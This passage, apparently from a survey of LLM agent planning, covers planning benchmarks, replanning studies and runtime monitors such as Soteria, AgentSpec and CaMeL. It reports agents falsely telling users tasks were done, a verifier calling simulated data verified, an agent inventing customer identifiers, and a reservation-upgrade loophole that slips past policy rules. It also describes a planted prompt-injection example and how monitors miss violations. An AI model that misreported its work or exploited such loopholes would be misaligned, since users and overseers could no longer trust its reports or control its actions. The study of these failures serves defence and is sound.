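The benchmark has 50 tasks, ten in each of five domains. Blocksworld, Gripper (a robot carries balls between rooms) and Logistics are standard planning domains. The two new domains involve assigning web traffic to servers and placing hospital patients in suitable beds. Each task has a PDDL model, but the language models receive only a description in ordinary English, which includes every action's requirements and effects. Two tasks in each domain have no solution.

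In the offline version, the model returns a complete plan or declares the task unsolvable, and VAL checks the plan. In the online version, it works through tool calls of three kinds:

- Queries return information without changing anything. They cover the goal, the objects, the action rules, the current state and the actions taken so far.
- Actions change the state if their preconditions hold, and return only an acknowledgement. An action whose preconditions fail ends the episode, which then counts as a failure.
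- A final call reports either that the goal is true or that no plan exists.

A malformed call, such as one with a misspelt name, only returns an error message. Every call counts towards a limit hidden from the agent. For solvable tasks, the limit is 20 calls or three times the length of the shortest plan, whichever is larger.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Offline, each model used six prompting strategies, ranging from a direct request to a search over partial plans. Online, each used three agent designs. ReAct, the basic design, alternates between a written reasoning step and a tool call. Reflexion adds written lessons after malformed calls, and Critic has a second copy of the model review each proposed action. Each pairing of a model with a strategy or design ran on 50 tasks, for a total of 1,200 offline and 600 online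 episodes.

### An agent can always match the offline planner

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that acting online need not be harder than planning offline. For any offline planner P, there is an online agent that does at least as well as P on every task that meets two conditions:

1. A fixed series of c queries gives the agent all the information in P's task description.
2. If P's plan has n actions, the limit allows at least c + n + 1 calls.

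The agent makes the c queries, reconstructs the task description and runs P on it internally. If P declares the task unsolvable, the agent reports that. Otherwise it executes the actions in P's plan in order and then reports that it has finished, which takes c + n + 1 calls in total. The simulator starts in the same s₀ and uses the same γ as the validator, so if P's plan is valid, each action can be executed in turn and the last state satisfies the goal. If P's answer is wrong, P fails too, so the agent can't do worse than P.

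In this benchmark, four queries are enough. A shortest plan with L actions therefore needs L + 5 calls. That is at most 20 if L is 15 or less, and less than 3L if L is larger, so a shortest plan always fits within the limit. Longer plans might exceed it, but every successful offline plan in the experiment fit within it.

The proof also relies on the classical assumptions. If customers could place orders while the agent ran its queries, P's plan might no longer work by the time the agent executed it. In the benchmark, only the agent's actions change anything, so when an agent does worse than the same model offline, the cause must be what information it collects, how its prompts present that information, or when it commits to an action.

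### Results

| Success on the 40 solvable tasks | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, direct request | 12.5% | 57.5% | 25.0% | 45.0% |
| Offline, best of six strategies | 27.5% | 77.5% | 25.0% | 65.0% |
| Online, ReAct | 7.5% | 40.0% | 12.5% | 32.5% |

GPT-4o got the best offline result, solving 31 of the 40 tasks when prompted to reason step by step before writing the plan. It solved only 16 when acting online. The last row also gives each model's best online result, because neither Reflexion nor Critic ever beat ReAct.

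Impossible actions ended about two thirds of the online episodes on solvable tasks. A state query would have exposed most of these errors, and the instructions advised agents to make one when unsure, but only 7.3% of actions followed a query made since the previous action. In 58% of the episodes with at least one action, the agent never queried the state. The critic read the same history as the agent and couldn't make queries, so it left the share of impossible actions almost unchanged. It also used up calls, so 15% of its episodes on solvable tasks ran out of them, compared with 0.6% for ReAct.

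The shortage of queries explains why the agents gained nothing from being online, but not why they did worse than offline planners, which make no queries either. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the more likely cause is that agents commit to single actions before they have a complete plan. The experiment did not test this. A direct test would require the agent to write out a full plan before its first action, as the agent in the proof does.

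One impossible action ends an online agent's episode, just as it makes an offline plan invalid, so the two settings are equally strict. But because the episode ends there, the experiment cannot measure how well agents recover from errors, and being able to recover is one of the main reasons to act step by step.

Observation also adds little here, as in any classical task, because a query can only correct the agent's own mistakes in tracking the state. In the database example, by contrast, only an observation can reveal the late order.

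The sample is small, with one run per combination. GPT-4o's best offline result is still clearly higher than its best online result, with 95% intervals of 65–90% and 25–55% respectively. The differences between prompting strategies are less certain, and none remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The models are also old. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues deliberately chose models that were not trained for long reasoning, and the frontier models that Corrêa and colleagues tested plan far better.

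### Tasks without a solution

The models correctly identified the task as unsolvable in only 32 of the 360 episodes where no plan existed (8.9%). They wrongly declared a task unsolvable in one of the 1,440 episodes on solvable tasks.

Thirteen of the 22 correct offline answers concern a single Gripper task, in which neither gripper is free and neither holds a ball. There is a very short proof that this task is unsolvable. Picking up a ball requires a free gripper, dropping one requires a held ball, and moving to another room doesn't change the grippers, so the robot can never pick up or drop a ball. The models still failed to recognize that the task was unsolvable in 11 of 24 offline attempts. On the other nine unsolvable tasks, they were right in nine of 216 attempts.

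Online, about nine in ten missed cases ended with an impossible action. In a real system, an agent that failed this way would keep trying commands on a job that cannot succeed.

### Tests with newer models

Other experiments with newer models vary the conditions that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues held fixed. In the simulator experiment by Göbel and colleagues, an impossible move did not end the run, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as well working step by step as it did generating whole plans. On one group of ten hard tasks, however, it solved two step by step and five with whole plans.

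*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of answering questions with database and search tools. One agent chose each tool call after reading the previous result. The other wrote a complete plan, executed it, and replanned only if a call failed or returned nothing. The second method is close to FF-Replan, except that a wrong but non-empty result does not trigger replanning.

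Working step by step was not consistently more accurate than planning ahead, and planning ahead typically used a third to half as many input tokens. GPT-5-mini's accuracy never differed by more than about two percentage points between the two methods. Gemini 3 Flash scored 15 and 17 points higher when planning ahead on two of the five datasets. One reason may be that, when working step by step, it often repeated a failed call with the same arguments. On one of these datasets, it did this at least once in 29% of tasks, compared with 2% when it planned ahead. Otani and colleagues suspect that having to plan all the remaining steps pushes the model to change its approach.

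This agrees with the idea that agents do badly when they commit to one action at a time, but the tasks only involved reading data. An agent that runs a wrong search wastes a few tokens and can try again, but a wrong deletion may remove everything a new plan would need.

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,109 tasks that needed a whole plan and 900 that needed only the next one to three actions in a partly finished run, given its history. It also included 400 requests that an agent should refuse because it had no way to fulfil them.

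| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan correct | 19.5% | 74.5% | 71.3% | 64.1% |
| Next actions correct | 57.6% | 77.4% | 80.1% | 77.3% |
| Refused: contradictory requirements | 78% | 80% | 65% | 72% |
| Refused: missing information | 39% | 40% | 43% | 19% |
| Refused: missing tool | 30% | 75% | 65% | 16% |
| Refused: image not accessible | 64% | 89% | 16% | 53% |

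Choosing the next one to three actions is a smaller job than planning the whole task, so the higher scores for next actions do not show that acting step by step is more reliable. If each choice had an independent 80% chance of being correct, a model would get five in a row right only about a third of the time. The models also worked from supplied histories, so they did not have to deal with the results of their own earlier mistakes.

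The newer models are much better at producing whole plans, but they have improved less evenly at refusing impossible requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused them less often than the older GPT-4o in all four categories. GPT-4o's rates here are far above the 8.9% in the other experiment, so the kind of impossibility matters. A contradiction in the request is easier to notice than a missing truck that makes one delivery impossible. A language model judged these answers, and the tasks had no PDDL model, so the figures are less certain than VAL's verdicts.

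### Ninety-five failed runs

Agents that rarely check the state may still come across evidence that they are wrong. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined how often this happened in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Most of the tasks were research questions that required web searches, files or code. For each run, the researchers identified the earliest error that led to the failure and looked for anything in the record that contradicted it.

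In 68 runs (72%), the record contained such evidence before the failure. The agents treated it as follows:

| What happened to the evidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| An agent had it in its input but never mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent acknowledged it and carried on unchanged | 19 |
| An agent acted on it | 7 |
| Other | 1 |

In 60 of the 68 runs (88%), an agent had the evidence but did not act on it. In one run, an agent whose job was to verify results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

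An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and 34 runs included a response, usually a retry or a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the same false belief, so the agents repeated a similar loop. Restoring the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In most of the others, the fault was already in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agents would have repeated it.

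Wang and colleagues also describe a run from another benchmark that resembles the softbot researchers' *core-dump* example. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. Instead of finding the account with that name, it renamed its own chat account to "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent the next 81 turns waiting for a reply.

The percentages warrant caution because a language model, Claude, did all the annotation, and the study did not check its agreement with human annotators. However, 88 of the runs had an independent human label for the decisive mistake, and Claude placed the start of the error within one step of that label in 59% of them. Perfect agreement was not expected, since the start of an error and the decisive mistake are not quite the same thing.

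The study also left out successful runs, so it cannot show how often agents ignore evidence across all runs. Suppose agents see contradicting evidence in 1,000 runs, act on it in 900 and succeed in all of those. A study of the 100 failures would find that the agents ignored the evidence every time, although they used it in 90% of all runs. The finding that replanning left the error in place has the same limit, since a replan that removed the error might have turned the run into a success. The study does establish that many failures happen when the necessary information is already in the agent's input, so more observations alone would not have prevented them.

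### Plans that agents declare but do not follow

An execution monitor is useful only if the agent follows the plan that the monitor checks. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this, using three 2026 models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B). The models first wrote a plan, then acted in a ReAct loop with the plan in their prompt. A program checked whether they carried out the declared steps in order, allowing extra actions in between.

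The agents kept to the plan in 12–45% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark, on household tasks in a text simulator (ALFWorld), web tasks (Mind2Web) and software repairs (SWE-bench). On a fourth benchmark, WebArena, they did so in 42–68% of runs. Agents kept to longer plans less often. In ALFWorld, they kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

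The exact percentages are uncertain because it is hard to tell when an action fulfils a step written in ordinary language. On 100 sampled runs, the program's agreement with two human annotators was only 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators' agreement with each other was hardly better, at 0.35. Departing from a plan is also not always a mistake, since an agent that learns something new should sometimes change course.

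Oota and colleagues also built programs that enforce the plan's structure, so the agent has to work through the plan. The table shows success rates on the household tasks.

| Method | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No declared plan | 44.0% | 53.5% | 11.2% |
| Plan in the prompt, not enforced | 48.0% | 54.0% | 15.3% |
| Enforced plan, never revised | 55.6% | 55.0% | 51.5% |
| Enforced plan, revised during execution | 63.3% | 66.2% | 55.0% |
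| Subgoals assigned to separate workers | 84.0% | 71.4% | 60.0% |
| Several plans executed, best run chosen | 91.8% | 79.6% | 49.5% |

DeepSeek-V4's rise from 48% to 92% is the most striking result, but the last method executes several plans and keeps the most promising run, which is possible in a simulator but rarely with a production database.

Comparing the third and fourth rows comes closest to measuring the value of replanning. In both, a program enforces the plan, but only in the fourth can the agent revise the remaining steps after seeing results. Revision helped all three models on the household tasks, by 4 to 11 points, but across all four benchmarks it gave the higher success rate in only seven of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On software repairs, Qwen3.6 succeeded 30.3% of the time without revision and 23.9% with it. Replanning after observations therefore does not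 reliably improve results, even when a program makes the agent do it.

A language model's ratings of the household plans' quality barely correlated with success (between −0.06 and 0.18). A person who approves a plausible plan therefore gets little assurance about what the agent will do. Approval gives more assurance if a program forces the agent to follow the plan or ask for approval again before departing from it.

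### What feedback has to change

Even an agent that looks for evidence can misread it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines tests in which Claude models acted on real outside systems. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it. Some disregarded or explained away signs that their surroundings were real. When fresh copies of one model saw the same outputs without the preceding history, they were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Another model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica, though it later realised its mistake and stopped. Anthropic cautions that a model's written reasoning may not show what it believes, and it found that recklessness also played a part. Stronger hints that the environment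 was real hardly changed one model's actions until the evidence was unambiguous.

*Before Agents Decide* (2026) proposes that an agent should judge whether its evidence is ready before it acts, and that designers should build in evidence gathering as a skill. This would address the shortage of queries, but it leaves the judgement to the same model that may be misreading the evidence.

Replanning can correct an agent's false belief only if the agent observes something that would differ depending on whether the belief is true. Many tool replies don't provide such an observation. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents schedule a meeting, then silently renamed the field for its participants from *attendees* to *guests*. The new tool definition listed *guests*, but agents often copied *attendees* from their earlier call. The service accepted the call, ignored the unknown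 field and stored a meeting without participants. Across several such changes, all fully documented, experienced agents succeeded in 26% to 49% of runs, while agents new to the task succeeded in 88% to 100%. In 347 of the 348 failed runs, the agent told the user that the task was done.

The call returned "accepted" whether or not it had worked, so the agent couldn't use the reply to tell the two cases apart. The same is true of the copy command's success message in the database example. Suppose 1% of copies miss a late order. If the message always appears, the probability of a missing order is still 1% after the agent reads it. Now suppose the agent counts the orders on both servers. The counts always differ if an order is missing, but they also differ for harmless reasons in 0.1% of complete copies. After a mismatch, the probability of a missing order is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001), or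 about 91%.

The agent then has to give up the old belief, and many of the 95 failed runs went wrong at this step. The benchmark *STALE* (2026) tests whether models act on new information that makes their memory outdated, and the best model reached 55.2% accuracy. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 cases in which small trained models ignored what they had just observed in a household simulator. Adding an explicit description of the true state to the history corrected the models' answers about it and markedly raised their success rate, but such a description isn't readily available in a real system.

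In another test, DeepSeek V3.2 worked in a ReAct loop and was asked to predict each result, compare it with the observation and update its description of the state. This raised success by only 0.7 to 3.1 points, although smaller models trained to do it often gained much more.

FF-Replan doesn't have this problem because a program passes the observed state to the planner as the new initial state, without the last plan's assumptions. An LLM agent normally keeps its whole history, so after the mismatch its input contains both "copy complete" and the two different counts. If it relies on "copy complete" when it replans, it will still plan to switch and delete. A program around the agent can prevent this by storing *new-copy* as a fact, setting it to false when the counts differ, and refusing the switch until a new comparison shows that they match.

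Such checks take time and money. Xu and colleagues found that reading the stored result back after each write worked but more than doubled the number of model calls. Kernels like those of Shakey's monitor can reduce this overhead, because the agent then has to check only the facts in the next action's kernel.

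## Soteria: verified branching plans with a runtime monitor

Soteria checks an LLM agent's plan in advance and also blocks forbidden tool calls during execution. Researchers at Princeton University and the software company Snowflake built it for agents that handle requests under a written policy, such as an airline's rules on cancellations. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, describe four stages:

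1. Once per domain, a language model drafts formal rules from the policy and the tools' documentation, and people correct them.
2. For each request, a language model writes a plan with branches.
3. A program verifier tries to prove three properties of the plan. If a proof fails, the language model receives the error and revises the plan, up to eight times.
4. A language model carries out the plan through tool calls, and a runtime monitor checks each call before it runs.

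If no plan passes within the limit, Soteria continues with the best partly verified plan and relies on the monitor.

### Tool contracts and policy rules

A tool contract in Soteria has a precondition on a call's inputs and a postcondition on its inputs and outputs. A payment tool, for example, may require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and return a confirmation number. Each contract covers a single call. Policy rules cover the whole sequence of calls, including their arguments and results. One airline rule allows the agent to cancel a reservation only after checking that the customer has not yet flown any part of it:

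∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: No-Flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

In words, a call c′ to the tool No-Flown must return "true" for a reservation before any call c can cancel it. The symbol ≺ means "came before". Other rules restrict where a value may come from. For example, a refund must be calculated from the reservation that the agent looked up.

A policy rule resembles a precondition in PDDL, but it refers to the record of the agent's calls rather than the state of the system. Suppose a rule in the database example requires a call to *back-up* before *delete-old*. The rule would stop an agent from deleting the old data even if a nightly job had made a complete backup, because the agent's own record contains no call to *back-up*. It would also allow the deletion if the agent had made a backup that somebody else had since removed.

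People check the draft of Soteria's contracts against the policy, clause by clause, and add what is missing, rather than having the system learn the contracts from traces. This took He and colleagues a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 rules.

### A cancellation plan with a missing check

Suppose a customer asks to cancel reservation RES123. The policy, in simplified form, has two requirements: the customer must not have flown any part of the trip, and the booking must be at most 24 hours old. The language model writes this plan:

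| State | Tool call | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | Get the reservation | Check age |
| Check age | Calculate *hrs*, the hours since booking | Decide |
| Decide | None | Cancel if *hrs* ≤ 24, otherwise Not permitted |
| Cancel | Cancel the reservation | Done |
| Done | End: request completed | |
| Not permitted | End: request refused | |

The condition on a transition, such as *hrs* ≤ 24, is called a guard. This plan branches on what the agent finds out, as the softbot researchers' contingent plans do. It handles the age of the booking correctly but never checks whether the customer has already flown.

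Soteria translates the plan into Dafny, a programming language with an automated verifier. For each state s, the translation builds a formula Σ(s) describing what is known about the plan's variables in that state. Each tool call adds its postcondition to the formula, and each branch adds its guard. Dafny then tries to prove three properties.

**Tool contracts.** Every call must satisfy its tool's precondition. If the plan calls tool a with arguments v in state s under guard g, Dafny has to prove Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ Pₐ(v), where Pₐ is a's precondition.

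**Progress.** The plan must not get stuck before it reaches an end state. Dafny has to prove Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ, meaning that whenever Σ(s) holds, at least one guard out of s is true. The guards above cover every case. If the language model had written *hrs* < 24 and *hrs* > 24, a booking exactly 24 hours old would have no next state, and the proof would fail. Soteria also rejects plans containing a state that no run can reach.

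Every path through the plan must comply with every policy rule. The translation adds a log of calls with their order, arguments and results, and Dafny must prove at each end state that the log satisfies the rules. On the path to "Not permitted", the log contains no cancellation, so the rule about flown flights holds trivially. On the path to "Done", the log contains a cancellation but no call to No-Flown, so the proof fails and the language model receives the name of the broken rule.

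The repaired plan has to call No-Flown and branch on the answer, continuing to the age check if it is "true" and ending in "Not permitted" otherwise. The call alone would not be enough, because the rule requires the answer "true" and Dafny can't assume the call will return it.

Soteria accepts only plans without loops. Because of this and the progress proof, a run that follows the plan reaches an end state in at most as many steps as the plan has states, provided the tools respond. But the plan can't contain an instruction such as "copy until it works", which a strong cyclic policy allows.

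To keep plans short, the language model can call sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling or refunding. Dafny verifies each sub-plan separately, and the main plan relies only on that sub-plan's contract. With sub-plans, GPT-5.4-mini produced a fully verified plan in 65 of 68 attempts. Without sub-plans, it did so in 38 of 60. Each attempt includes its retries.

A plan that VAL accepts reaches the goal in the planning model, but none of the three properties Soteria proves requires a plan to reach a goal. A plan that went straight to "Not permitted" would pass every check, because it would make no calls and so break no rules. Whether a verified plan does what the customer asked still depends on the language model that wrote it.

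### Checking every call

A language-model agent carries out the plan. It sees the remaining steps as a flowchart, which Soteria shortens as results arrive, but it may depart from the plan by choosing other calls. The runtime monitor handles each proposed call as follows.

1. It checks the tool's precondition.
2. It adds the proposed call to the record provisionally and evaluates the policy rules.
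3. If a rule would be broken, it blocks the call and tells the agent why.
4. Otherwise the call runs, and the monitor checks the result against the postcondition. If that fails, it aborts the task, because the proofs relied on a contract that has turned out to be wrong.

If the agent tries to cancel RES123 without calling No-Flown, the monitor blocks the cancellation and names the missing call. The agent can then call No-Flown and, if it returns "true", try again. The monitor evaluates the rules on actual values, so it doesn't need a theorem prover and adds almost no delay.

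The record never breaks a rule that the monitor can check before a call. This follows by induction, because an empty record breaks no such rule and the monitor lets a call run only if the record would still break none with that call added. It holds regardless of the plan or the language model's behaviour. It doesn't cover rules about the result of the call being made, because the monitor can check those only afterwards.

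Soteria also has a strict mode that permits only the calls in the plan. If the customer asks about reservation RES456 while the agent is about to cancel RES123, strict mode blocks the lookup of RES456 because it isn't the next step. The ordinary monitor allows the lookup because it breaks no rule.

In either mode, a check can be out of date by the time the agent acts. Any earlier check satisfies the rule about flown flights, however old it is. If the agent calls No-Flown, waits an hour for the customer's confirmation and then cancels, a flight may have departed in the meantime.

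### Prohibitions and obligations

The rule about flown flights is a prohibition. An agent breaks it by making a particular call at the wrong time, so a monitor can enforce it by blocking that call. Other rules are obligations, which require the agent to do something later. One benchmark in He and colleagues' tests requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. Similarly, an owner who lets an agent stop all writes to a database would want the agent to allow them again.

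An agent breaks an obligation by stopping before it has taken a required action. Every call it made may have been allowed, in which case the monitor had nothing to block. Soteria's monitor checks for outstanding obligations at the end of the task, but that check cannot perform the missing action. The proof before execution is more useful here because it covers every end state of the plan. If some path stops writes and ends without allowing them again, Dafny rejects the plan. The proof doesn't help if the agent crashes or abandons the plan halfway.

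Enforcing prohibitions one call at a time can also leave an agent with no permitted way to finish. Suppose the shop's owner has two rules:

- Never copy to the new server after the switch, because that could erase new orders.
- Never delete the old data until a comparison shows that the new server has every order.

The late order arrives after the copy, and the agent switches without comparing the servers. The monitor allows the switch because neither rule restricts it. The comparison then fails, so the agent may neither copy again nor delete. The rules have left the agent at a dead end, although the monitor permitted every call. A planner that considers the branches in advance can avoid the dead end by comparing before the switch. Soteria makes avoiding it easier but does not guarantee it, because Soteria also accepts a plan that reaches this point and ends with a refusal.

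### Monitors without a verified plan

AgentSpec, a runtime monitor from 2025, works without a verified plan. Each of its rules names a kind of action and the conditions to test when the agent proposes it, and the monitor blocks calls that fail these tests. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a contract for each tool and a store of trusted facts. The system allows a call only if those facts satisfy the tool's precondition, and it stores the result only if the postcondition holds.

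ToolGate discards a result that fails the postcondition and leaves its stored facts unchanged. This is sensible for a search but could be misleading for a deletion, because the data may be gone even though the reply was malformed, and the stored facts would still list it as present. Aborting, as Soteria does, is safer in that case.

A monitor also depends on what its record contains. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent runs through a monitor with general rules, such as one requiring approval before any destructive action. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in one benchmark, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so the monitor had to flag every action of a risky type. To enforce an approval rule, an engineer first has to make sure the system records approvals.

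### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs with files and other tools. They compared it with four baselines: AgentSpec, Agent Behavioral Contracts (a monitor), NeMo Guardrails (a language model that judged each call), and an agent without any guardrail. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. The table shows the best baseline in each case.

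| Model | Airline: baseline | Airline: Soteria | Retail: baseline | Retail: Soteria | Toolathlon: baseline | Toolathlon: Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50% | 60% | 20.2% | 35.1% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% | 62% | 38.6% | 45.6% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 70% | 31.6% | 56.1% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% | 88% | 46.5% | 90.4% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

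Soteria had the highest success rate in every case and no violations. Part of its lead comes from the scoring, which counts a completed task as a failure if the agent broke a rule. If violations are ignored, the best baseline for GPT-5.4-mini matches Soteria's 60% on the airline tasks. For Opus 4.6 on the same tasks, Soteria still leads 88% to 70%.

On Toolathlon, agents in some cases completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without a guardrail. Opus completed 13 of the 43 tasks without a guardrail, five of them without a violation. With Soteria it completed eight, all without a violation. Several of the rules enforce good habits, such as listing a directory before writing a file, so a run that broke one may have done no harm. Whether Soteria's eight completions are a better result than the unguarded 13 depends on how much those rules matter.

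The large gain on retail tasks comes more from completing tasks than from preventing violations. Without a plan, Opus often collected all the information it needed and then handed the customer to a human, and it made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one. The plan specified which change to make and when.

An ablation on the airline tasks added Soteria's parts one at a time.

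| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: success | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| Verified plan | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| Verified plan with sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| The same with the monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Verification alone left 10 violations for one model and 24 for the other, because some plans were only partly verified and the agent did not have to follow them. Oota and colleagues likewise found that agents often depart from their declared plans. The monitor removed all remaining violations without reducing task completion, which stayed at 62% for Gemini and rose from 54% to 60% for GPT.

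The ablation does not test the monitor without a verified plan, so it does not show how much the plan adds once a monitor is running. AgentSpec comes closest to that case. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria averaged 50.8% success on the airline tasks and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. AgentSpec still averaged 4.4 violations per run, while Soteria had none. To save money, He and colleagues allowed three planning retries in these runs instead of eight.

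On airline tasks, Soteria raised Opus's cost per task from $0.32 without a guardrail to $0.80, because it makes a new plan after every customer message. On Toolathlon, where one plan per task is enough, Soteria lowered the cost from $0.97 to $0.43.

### What perfect conformance measures

Soteria's 100% conformance follows almost directly from its design. The evaluation counted violations of the same rules that the monitor enforces, so a working monitor should leave almost none. The result confirms that the monitor works, but not that the rules match the airline's policy.

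While auditing the results, He and colleagues found that they had encoded some policy rules wrongly and omitted others. They fixed both problems, so the final rules benefited from experience with the test tasks. A company writing rules for a new domain would not have that advantage at first.

The monitor may still miss some loopholes. In one unguarded run, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. According to He and colleagues, the upgrade is an unintended workaround that the policy does not permit, but none of their 24 airline rules forbids it. If the agent looks up the reservation again after the upgrade and confirms that the customer has not flown, both cancellation rules hold and the monitor allows the cancellation.

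### The verifier tax

An earlier study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), had much less success blocking unsafe calls. It tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on an older version of the airline and retail tasks. The language model that proposed each call also reviewed it before it ran. The agent had to revise rejected calls, but after a third rejection the system executed the last proposal anyway.

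The checker did best with GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, where it intercepted 94.1% of the non-compliant proposals. But in most settings, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without any violation.

| Safe success | No checker | Checker | Checker with the written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
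| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

Safe success was just as low or lower without the checker, so the checker did not cause these low rates. Forced execution after a third rejection also had little effect, since it happened in only 28 episodes and counting them all as failures would have changed no success rate by more than 0.3 percentage points.

A more important cause was that the models invented customer details. GPT-OSS-20B made up identifiers in 93.7% of its retail episodes. In one run without a checker, the customer declined to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the search succeeded. The checker would probably have approved this search, because its instructions were to approve any call that searches for a customer.

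Sah and colleagues call the extra work that checking causes the "verifier tax". Agents with a checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. The effect on completion was smaller. Agents completed 18.7% of the episodes in which the checker rejected something and no tool returned an error, compared with 21.3% of the episodes with neither a rejection nor a tool error. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes the finding as important but notes that it rests on a single study and needs replication.

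Soteria's results suggest that agents can be checked strictly and still succeed often, at least with stronger models and a program as the checker. But the two studies counted different violations. Soteria's retail rules would not have caught the invented customer. As listed, they require the agent to call one of two customer search tools before it changes an order, but they don't require it to search with details the customer gave. The record that the rules check contains only tool calls and their results, so no rule can compare a name with the customer's messages.

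### CaMeL: planning before reading untrusted text

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, does track where values come from. It protects agents against prompt injection, in which an email or web page contains instructions meant for the agent. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works.

1. A "privileged" language model reads the user's request, but no outside text, and writes a complete plan in a restricted form of Python.
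2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, executes the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs information from an untrusted text, a "quarantined" language model without access to tools extracts it.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each call, policy functions use these labels to allow or deny it.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. The plan reads the channel, extracts the address and sends the message. An instruction to delete files planted in the channel has no effect, because the plan contains no deletion and the quarantined model that reads the channel can't call tools. The planted text could still make that model return a wrong address, but a policy can then block the message because the address came from an untrusted source.

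*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes this limit in general terms. Fixing the plan first protects which calls can run, in what order and under which conditions, but not the values passed to those calls or used to choose between branches. Untrusted content can therefore still influence which planned branch the agent takes.

CaMeL also avoids the problem found in the ablation of Soteria, because an interpreter executes the plan and no language model can depart from it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing CaMeL's restricted Python with a language designed for security. Soteria already uses a special-purpose language for its plans, but that language is meant for verification.

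The original CaMeL checks policies only when a call is about to run, so it has the usual difficulty with obligations. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, also checks the whole plan beforehand. It turns the plan into a finite set of states and gives it to a model checker, a program that examines all paths through them. For example, one rule for a security team's agent requires that every incident ticket the agent opens is eventually resolved or passed on. If a path breaks a rule, the model checker returns that path and the privileged model revises the plan. In a test with seven deliberately faulty plans, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose most of the faults to break rules that CaMeL can't express.

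CaMeLoT can handle loops, which Soteria rejects, but it can prove less about values because it ignores branch conditions and assumes any branch could be taken. For the airline plan, it could prove that a call to No-Flown comes before the cancellation, but not that the call returned "true".

Planning before reading rules out tasks in which the untrusted text determines the actions. An agent can't carry out "do what Anna asks in her email" if the planner isn't allowed to read the email. "Follow the migration guide in this repository" fails for the same reason, unless the user reads the guide and puts the steps into the request. Foerster and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limitation of separating planning from reading.

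Other tasks remain possible if the planner can foresee what the agent might find. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where a cookie banner or an already open window can change the next step. Their plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches in AgentDojo, the benchmark of office and banking tasks on which CaMeL was first tested. On 109 screen-based tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without CaMeL's protection, the protected version solved 31 (28%) at the first attempt and 62 (57%) in at least one of five attempts. In ordinary use, an agent making five attempts would need a way to recognise the successful one and undo the effects of the others.

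## Checkpoints and undo for agents

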